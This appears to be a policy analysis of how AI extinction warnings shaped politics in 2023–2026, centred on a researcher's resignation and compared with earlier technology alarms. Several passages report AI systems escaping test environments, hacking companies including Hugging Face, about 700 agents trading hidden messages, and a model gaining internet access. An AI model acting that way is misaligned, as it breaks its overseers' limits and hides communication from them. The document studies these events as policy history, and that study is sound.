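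That April a House subcommittee held a round table on AI that turned "toward the existential", according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The members' worries were mixed. One feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about AI pornography, and a third thought a model might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. In mid-2026 the Office of Rep. Casar published a letter asking the Speaker for hearings about AI models that had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. The letter called these incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine". It based its request on recent events, a kind of evidence that persuaded people in Engagious's focus groups more than expert authority did.

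### How many politicians talk about it?

Most counts of parliamentary records cover AI as a whole. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in the US Congress and the British Parliament were still rising in 2020, well before ChatGPT. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on LessWrong, provides a more relevant count. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, then used GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI and how concerned they were about existential risk.

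Only about 20 of the 535 members of Congress took AGI seriously, and Claude found no substantial statements on AI at all from 151. Of the 21 members the author lists, seven were mainly worried about losing a race to China. Most of those with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, but concern was otherwise spread across the political spectrum. The author checked a sample of the quotations and found few errors, though the scores were noisy. One reader who worked in politics raised a more serious concern, that members can express worry about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Even so, the count is decent evidence that three years of warnings had convinced only a small part of Congress, at least in public.

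### Do rival accounts narrow the choices?

Warnings could influence governments by limiting the policies that officials think of, even without changing many politicians' minds. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make this argument about three rival accounts of AI in *The Stories We Govern By*. They compared how one text from each account describes the future, society, technology and people's power to change course. The texts were an essay on the danger of superintelligence by Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR.

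They found that all three treat the future as largely settled unless people adopt one particular remedy. Yudkowsky's institute expects extinction unless there is an international "off switch". Andreessen expects abundance as long as governments don't interfere. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities gain power over it, including the power to refuse it. A government that accepts any one of these accounts will tend to overlook other remedies, including those that none of the three proposes.

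Oldenburg and Papyshev see traces of the same thinking in policy. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, rests on the idea that danger grows with computing power, which draws attention away from harms that depend on how people use a system. They would prefer governments to record harm from AI systems, test rules on a small scale, revise them, and make it easier for injured people to get redress.

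The three manifestos do differ in the way Oldenburg and Papyshev describe, but they are weak evidence about governments, partly because manifestos are meant to be one-sided. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and leave that to later studies. Their own example of the British institute, whose work they call pluralistic, suggests that officials can combine several accounts. So does Biden's order, most of which was about other harms.

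They recognise that extinction is a problem for their alternative too. Nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but nobody could revise the rules after an extinction. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and limited, so governments can learn from them before the stakes get too high. That works if serious failures give some warning first. People who fear extinction often doubt that they would, because a capable system with the wrong goals might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

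### What would have happened without the warnings?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for AI risk, describes "unprecedented" international concern about extinction and says this concern needs an equally strong argument. Its three examples are the Bletchley summit, a large donation to the Future of Life Institute and SB 1047. The demand for a strong argument is reasonable, but the examples are weak evidence of influence on policy because they are a two-day meeting, a private gift and a bill that never became law.

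Without the extinction warnings, ChatGPT would still have drawn governments' attention to AI, and there would still have been hearings and probably a good deal of regulation. The European Union was already writing its AI law. China had binding rules for public generative AI services in force by August 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Those rules were largely about controlling content, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe China's AI policy as centred on development and social stability. The US Senate would almost certainly have wanted to question the head of OpenAI.

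The warnings made more difference to what governments did with that attention, and the best evidence comes from Britain. In April 2023 ministers responded to ChatGPT by committing £100 million to build a rival. By the end of June the same money was funding safety research, under a chairman who had warned that AI could destroy humanity. The technology had changed little in those two months, but the prime minister had met the executives and the extinction statement had come out. Other motives helped, including Sunak's wish for Britain to lead the world in something and the security services' worries about weapons. But a fund for building AI probably wouldn't have become a body that tests whether AI can escape its makers' control if nobody had warned that it might.

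The sums were small compared with the roughly £900 million that the British government had promised, before it announced the taskforce, for a supercomputer and other computing power for research. The American institute's budget was around a tenth of the British one's. By mid-2026 neither Britain nor the US Congress had passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI, although Britain's Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" before its election victory in 2024. The binding duties in California, New York and the European Union are modest. Most concern assessing, reporting and disclosing risks, and none limits how capable an AI system may become.

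The effects of ChatGPT and of the warnings are also hard to separate, because systems like ChatGPT prompted Hinton and Bengio to speak out. If the two scientists had said nothing after ChatGPT's release, Sunak might have spent the whole £100 million on a British chatbot. He would probably not have held a summit if they had given the same warnings in 2019, before ordinary people had used such a system.

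## What followed one researcher's resignation in September 2026?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Over three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. In the twelve weeks after his posts, senators argued over an AI safety bill, President Trump signed an accord with AI companies, and the British prime minister and a Chinese Communist Party journal warned about losing control of AI. Some of this was a response to Coxon, but much of it had begun before he resigned.

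### The thread and the replies, 8 to 13 September

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He expected that there would soon be superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and denied that this was a marketing stunt. In his experience, executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press but admitted their fear in private.

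Coxon also explained why people at the AI companies carried on. He said many at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He was more hopeful about cooperation, because he thought the attack on Hugging Face in July had made American companies more likely to agree on a slower pace. He thought preventing a global race might take more drastic steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

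Coxon gave no documents, test results or probabilities. His thread is useful testimony about what his colleagues believed, and they were free to contradict it, but it is much weaker evidence about AI itself. He seems to have had little to gain. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

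Three of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Newport, who quotes the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

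Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to about 2036. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, conflated the two periods and reported that Hubinger had put extinction at over 10% "this decade", which is much more alarming than what Hubinger wrote. Hinton's similar answer on *Newsnight* added a famous name to the estimate but no new evidence, since he had been giving such odds for years.

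Dario Amodei then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Coxon and Anthropic still disagreed about whether other companies would behave responsibly if Anthropic held back. That is a question of fact, although paddo took Amodei's response to show that the disagreement "was never about the facts". Amodei wanted everyone to slow down together while Anthropic went on building. AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September, after several company leaders had called for a slower pace.

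Reported views of the thread range from 100 million to 169 million, mostly because people checked a rising counter at different times. Axios gave 115 million on 9 September, Fortune (2026) more than 150 million on the 10th, and paddo 169 million on the 13th. The lowest figure comes from *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, whose summary says "100 million people" instead of views. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of readers was smaller, and nobody outside the company knows by how much.

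### Why this warning spread

People more senior than Coxon had said similar things before. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's resignation with earlier ones, including those of Hinton, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Leike's post had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's had about a million in its first 48 hours.

| Who left, and when | Position | Main warning | Support from colleagues | Public mood |
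|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks, at Google | Machines smarter than people could arrive much sooner than he had thought | Within a month, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies signed the extinction statement | Amazement at ChatGPT |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Ilya Sutskever left the same week; Altman agreed that there was more to do | Many saw a quarrel inside one company |
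| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Leader of a safeguards research team at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | None reported | Opinion was just turning against data centres |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by about 2030 | Three Anthropic researchers within days, then Amodei in part | Widespread opposition to data centres; AI agents had recently hacked companies |

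Coxon was the least prominent of the four, so his standing can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg puts more weight on the replies from Coxon's colleagues and on the backlash against data centres. By September, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centres, had moved to pause or restrict them. In the first three months of the year, local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

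The backlash probably gave Coxon a more receptive audience, but anger about electricity bills is different from fear of extinction. The summer's hacking incidents fit his message better. Unlike Hinton, Leike and Sharma, he could point to something that AI agents had already done. Engagious's focus groups had found that the same incident persuaded people who were not swayed by famous names.

The wording must have mattered too. Although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, a complaint about a company's priorities is much easier to ignore than a prediction that everyone might die within four years. Sharma's letter was even harder to summarise, with four footnotes by PC Gamer's count and a poem at the end.

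Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes the *availability cascade*, a term used by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. A few influential accounts can start one by sharing a post early on. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the thread's reach isn't evidence either way about whether Coxon was right. With only four cases that differ in so many ways, we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

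How many people a warning reaches is also a poor guide to its political effect. Lichtenberg thinks no earlier warning produced such an immediate response from both parties, which may be true of the first two days in Washington. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. But the warnings of May 2023 helped turn a British fund for AI development into a permanent body that tests AI. By early December 2026, nothing that followed Coxon's thread had lasted long enough to compare with that.

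### The bill that nobody had introduced

On 12 September, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with achieving what "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills hadn't managed". It reported that Cruz was now co-sponsoring an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. The three were negotiating a bill but had not introduced one. Three days later, they still had not released the text, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

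Plans for the bill also predated Coxon's resignation. On 30 July, Whitford (2026) reported Klobuchar's promise that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on an earlier one that the two had taken through committee in the previous Congress. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported a claim by people close to the talks that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. Given the earlier work, the resignation at most made the talks more urgent.

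The draft would have given AI developers a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those steps, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also have blocked unsafe models and that the law would have overridden state AI laws. As written, the draft went well beyond California's SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose information.

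The bill's momentum lasted about a day. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described objections from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. On the 15th, Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch, according to several senators. By the 16th, the window for passing a law before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

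On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month.

By late October the three senators were again close to a proposal, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a report by Punchbowl, a political news outlet. The company wanted to make the bill stricter by requiring public disclosure of risks, but it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. If the report is accurate, Anthropic, whose own staff had put the chance of extinction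 above 10%, was resisting one of the bill's main means of enforcement.

### The White House Accord

Trump opposed new restrictions from the start. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would end America's lead over China. But he announced that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House.

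That meeting took place on 29 September and produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

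In early October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The Accord got its first firm dates on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have common standards to check against. Outside audits go beyond what SB 53 requires, but the agreement is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by abandoning it.

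### The midterm elections

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but mainly about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so there is little reason to credit extinction warnings with the result.

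The election result could matter a good deal for the warnings, though. Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety did well. It judged strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. Before the election, House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber. They will have the votes to create it from January 2027.

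### London and Beijing

British politicians responded to Coxon's thread within days. A former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The government's main statement came on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

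Burnham went further than Sunak, who had told people in 2023 not to lose sleep over the risk. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

China's planning agency announced on 3 November that the government would speed up AI legislation. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American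 think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay is hard to reconcile with Trump's view that the warnings are a hoax to help China. A government that wanted only to slow America down would have little reason to tell its own officials, *Qiushi*'s main readers, that the danger is real. But the essay doesn't show that China would accept limits on its own companies.

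### What was already under way

The American government's most forceful action against an AI model in 2026 came before the resignation. By the end of June the Commerce Department had made Anthropic take two models offline and had then lifted the controls. On 6 July the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law. In July an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also lists three new bills in Congress, including one that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful systems. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. Amodei's theme was therefore familiar inside the industry six weeks before his essay.

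Pressure increased in August, when two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 AI agents had worked together in the Hugging Face attack and traded hidden messages over seven days. OpenAI halted a major training run after the incident, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records and stop similar tests.

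The best evidence that people acted in response to Coxon is that they mentioned him. Timing alone is weak evidence because so much else was happening.

| What happened | What came before 8 September | Link to the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | The employees' letter on pacing, July | Strong: he answered Coxon by name |
| Senator Ruben Gallego's call for a Senate select committee on AI | The July incidents and several AI bills | Strong: his office named Coxon and Hubinger |
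| OpenAI's appeal to Congress for a safety law, 9 September | Months of debate over federal rules | Plausible: it came the next day |
| Coalition letter to the Senate, 16 September | A call for Congress to investigate OpenAI, July | Partial: it cited both the incidents and "whistleblower accounts" |
| The Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz bill | Klobuchar's promise, 30 July | Partial: perhaps more urgency |
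| White House Accord | Talks on voluntary standards, by 1 July | Partial: probably the timing |
| Sanders's planned pause bill | His letter asking companies to pause, August | Weak |
| Senator Josh Hawley's questions to OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Weak: he asked about the attack |
| OpenAI's second training pause, from 20 September | Its August pause | Weak: a model had gained access to the internet |
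| Burnham's speech and the *Qiushi* essay | British and Chinese work on AI safety since 2023 | No direct evidence |

Senator Ruben Gallego's response is the clearest case. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, presents his request as following reports of Coxon's departure and repeats Hubinger's estimate. Although the response began with extinction, the letter ranges much more widely, over jobs, children, elections and energy.

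The coalition letter shows how hard it is to separate Coxon's influence from that of the incidents. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote that the incidents and whistleblower accounts, "taken together", required a strong response (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause as well as groups that focus on extinction. They could have written much the same letter in August, but fewer senators would probably have felt the need to answer it.

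It is harder to tell whether the resignation prompted OpenAI's appeal to Congress. LaCasse reports that on 9 September the company urged congressional offices to "act now", and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a four-part strategy for safety rules. The company probably did not devise the whole strategy overnight, but it may well have brought the announcement forward.

Of the larger responses, the Accord is the most plausibly linked to the resignation. The White House had been discussing voluntary standards since the start of July and by the end of August had settled on a secret framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Without the alarm over Coxon's thread, it might have kept working in private. Instead, Johnson announced the White House meeting a week after the thread, at the same press conference where he dismissed the fear of extinction as overstated. The resignation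 therefore probably affected the timing and publicity of the companies' promises more than the decision to keep them voluntary.

Sharma's resignation gives a rough idea of what Coxon's might have achieved without the summer's incidents. Sharma left the same company seven months earlier, also with a warning, and drew no comparable political response. His letter was vaguer, and no senior colleague is known to have endorsed it publicly, which may explain some of the difference. But by September Congress also had bills in draft, and two companies had admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems, so politicians had more to act on than Coxon's warning.

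## How do these warnings compare with earlier alarms about technology?

Most of the earlier alarms that people compare with warnings about AI came from outsiders who feared what a new medium would do to children. The extinction warnings are more like three other cases, in which experts in a technology feared it would cause a disaster. Biologists worried about moving genes between species, an engineer worried about tiny machines that copy themselves, and programmers worried about how computers stored dates. None of the three cases ended in disaster, but the reasons differ.

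| Alarm | Who raised it | Feared harm | Evidence at the time | What governments did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books, 1950s | A psychiatrist, clergy, parents | Juvenile crime | Case histories of troubled children | US Senate hearings | Publishers censored themselves; worry moved on to other media |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists doing the work | New diseases or cancers | Theory | Safety guidelines, later relaxed | No known outbreak |
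| Ozone loss, 1974 | Two chemists | More skin cancer | Theory and laboratory chemistry | A treaty in 1987 | The warning proved right |
| Self-replicating nanomachines, from 1986 | An engineer, then a computer scientist | Destruction of life on Earth | Theory | Funded the field; studied toxic particles | Nobody has built one |
| Year 2000 computer fault | Programmers | Failures in banking, power and transport | Faults that anyone could reproduce | Large-scale repairs | Few serious failures |
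| AI extinction, since 2023 | AI scientists, executives, campaigners | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Theory and some recent incidents | Testing institutes, disclosure laws, voluntary promises | Unknown |

### Radio, comic books and video games

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, critics said that novels wasted young minds. By the early twentieth century, they were saying that radio was displacing reading, and now they complain that young people don't read enough. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* collects these examples and points out that the complaints contradict each other from one generation to the next.

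The alarm over comic books went furthest in the United States. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which argued that comics led children into crime. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings that spring, and the publishers soon adopted a code that required good to always triumph over evil. Almost sixty years later the researcher Carol Tilley went through Wertham's papers and found that he had altered and exaggerated some of the children's accounts.

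The argument over video games has moved into medicine. The World Health Organization added "gaming disorder" to its classification of diseases in 2019. *Moral panic and gaming disorder* describes a survey of 2,000 South Koreans that tested whether people who worry about the media and think badly of the young are more likely to support treating heavy gaming as an illness. Such a survey can help explain who supports the diagnosis, but it can't establish whether the illness is real.

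These cases fit Orben's cycle, in which each new medium sets off the same worries and the same late research, but they are a poor match for the extinction warnings. The heads of AI companies have signed a statement about extinction, whereas comic publishers never announced that comics might ruin a generation. Wertham feared for children's morals, so his readers' views on what children ought to enjoy affected whether they believed him, but whether human extinction would be bad doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Unfamiliarity also explains less of the alarm about AI, since Hinton and Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they became alarmed.

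### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg gave a lecture in Erice, Sicily, about joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. That evening about eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering, as Berg recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. They had a fairly specific worry, that a strain of *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer, because this usual laboratory bacterium also lives in the human gut.

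Some biologists thought the precautions would slow research too much. At a first meeting on the subject at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, Francis Black of Yale said that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He said that anyone who believed in that goal ought to "accept some risk". His argument, quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, resembles the claim that slowing AI would delay cures for disease.

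*A Controversy On Tape* reports that the participants at another conference in 1973 decided to take their concerns to the public. This led Berg and other leading biologists to publish a letter in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. They asked colleagues to postpone only two types of experiment, according to *Trust in Science*: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

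Researchers seem to have respected the pause, which lasted until a second Asilomar meeting on 24–27 February 1975. There they replaced it with precautions that increased with the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976, which set four levels of laboratory security and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, still halted some experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months.

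The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, after its own researchers had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able than the virus to infect mice. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the episode.

When no harm follows precautions, the danger may never have been there, or the precautions may have worked. Here we can largely tell which, because laboratories did vastly more of this work after the rules were relaxed and still caused no known outbreak. The biologists had overestimated the danger of most of these experiments. But their alarm delayed some research by perhaps a few years, and it led to the tests that proved them wrong.

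The Future of Life Institute held its own conference at Asilomar in 2017 to agree on principles for AI, and in a 2023 letter it called for a pause similar to the one Berg had called for in 1974. The circumstances were much less favourable. The people who called for the 1974 pause were giving up their own experiments. Their field had few laboratories, and most of them relied on public grants that the NIH could withdraw. In 2023 most of the signatories were asking other people, who had private investors, to stop.

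Asilomar also dealt mainly with accidents. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the deliberate use of disease as a weapon, came into force a month after Asilomar. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while governments negotiated the treaty. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A voluntary agreement among careful scientists can't do much to stop a government that wants a dangerous technology.

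### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, and warned what might happen if one that could copy itself escaped. If that machine and every copy each took 1,000 seconds to make another, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. In less than two days, if the raw material lasted, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler called this danger "grey goo", and the idea became more famous than the rest of the book.

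Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear of nanotechnology to a much larger audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He also worried about genetic engineering and intelligent robots, and his concern about robots made the essay an early warning of extinction from AI. He argued that all three technologies could copy themselves, which made a single mistake far more dangerous than one bomb. He wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether.

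The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that the machines were impossible. He said a robot arm would itself be made of atoms, so its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where a reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they picked up. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with great precision. In 2003, at the end of a published exchange of letters, Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

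By then newspapers had reported that the Prince of Wales feared grey goo, although he later wrote that he had never used the phrase and didn't believe in the danger. Physics World complained that there was another scare story or announced breakthrough almost every week. The British government had asked the country's academies of science and engineering to investigate. Many participants at one of the academies' workshops thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Others worried more about nanotubes and other very small particles, which might harm health in unpredictable ways.

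The academies published their final report in July 2004. The Royal Society's page introducing it, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), stresses the "immediate need" for research on such particles and recommends rules to control people's exposure to them. Policy has mostly followed that course. Since 2013, for example, the European Union has required cosmetics makers to label nanomaterial ingredients.

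Drexler had changed his emphasis too. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves. The paper's announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still describes runaway replicators as theoretically possible. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler explained that machines that can't copy themselves are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He also complained that fear of grey goo had set back rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues.

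The British inquiry is some evidence against that last complaint. It focused on an ordinary hazard even though it took place at the height of the headlines, which may well have helped prompt it.

The closest precedent for the AI warnings is the fear that self-replicating nanomachines would consume the living world, known as "grey goo". Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, raised the fear from theory, the technologist Bill Joy repeated it, and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley dismissed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky took it seriously enough to want a superintelligence built quickly as protection. The fear faded without being tested, because nobody tried to build such a machine. Drexler later offered the reassurance that nobody had much reason to build one, but this doesn't carry over to AI, since companies have a strong incentive to build what the warnings describe. The episode still shows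 how an expert can follow a sound calculation, such as the doubling of replicators, to a danger that depends on a machine nobody may ever be able to make.

### The year 2000 fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. A program that calculated someone's age or the interest on a loan could be wrong by a century. When the US Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996, the estimated cost of repairs was $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*.

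The federal estimate turned out to be far too high. By 1999 officials expected to spend a little over $8 billion, according to Democracy Now!'s *Y2K Computer Bug*. Private companies more often guessed too low. AT&T raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's raised its estimate from $8 million to $30 million, according to a Senate committee's report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

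In February 1999, after ten hearings, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it could not predict how the problem would turn out, because "The data simply does not exist."

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The US Senate's Y2K committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that the press had underreported trouble abroad because many people were too embarrassed to talk about it (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Bennett had spent two years urging people to prepare, so he had some interest in the danger having been real. But some failures did serious harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

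Experts still disagree about whether the spending is the reason so little went wrong. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea, along with many small businesses, prepared much less than the United States did and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that some of these places relied less on computers, and that others received software that American suppliers had already repaired. Both sides are probably partly right. Important systems failed when engineers moved a computer's clock forward, so those systems needed repair. It is much less clear that everyone had to repair minor systems in advance instead of waiting to see what broke.

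Successful prevention looks a lot like a false alarm afterwards. If governments impose strict rules on AI and no catastrophe follows, people could argue about whether the rules worked or the danger was never real, as they did about the year 2000 computer fault. They would have even less evidence this time, because engineers knew the cause, date and remedy of the year 2000 fault and could produce the failure safely on a spare machine.

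### The argument from failed alarms

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses this history to dismiss the extinction warnings. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says all the earlier ones proved wrong. He cites *The New Republic*, which announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity spread instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not support 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, but Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years.

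The last example damages his case. The figure of seven million counts deaths that governments officially attributed to Covid-19, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit had predicted a terrible pandemic just before one began, and was wrong mainly about its scale, if at all.

Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts could have been an existential catastrophe. He thinks the danger fell because governments dismantled many of their weapons. So by his own account, people were right to fear one technology, and acting on that fear helped. He offers little argument about AI itself. He writes that the question is not whether the warnings are right, "since they are not", and moves on to why people believe them.

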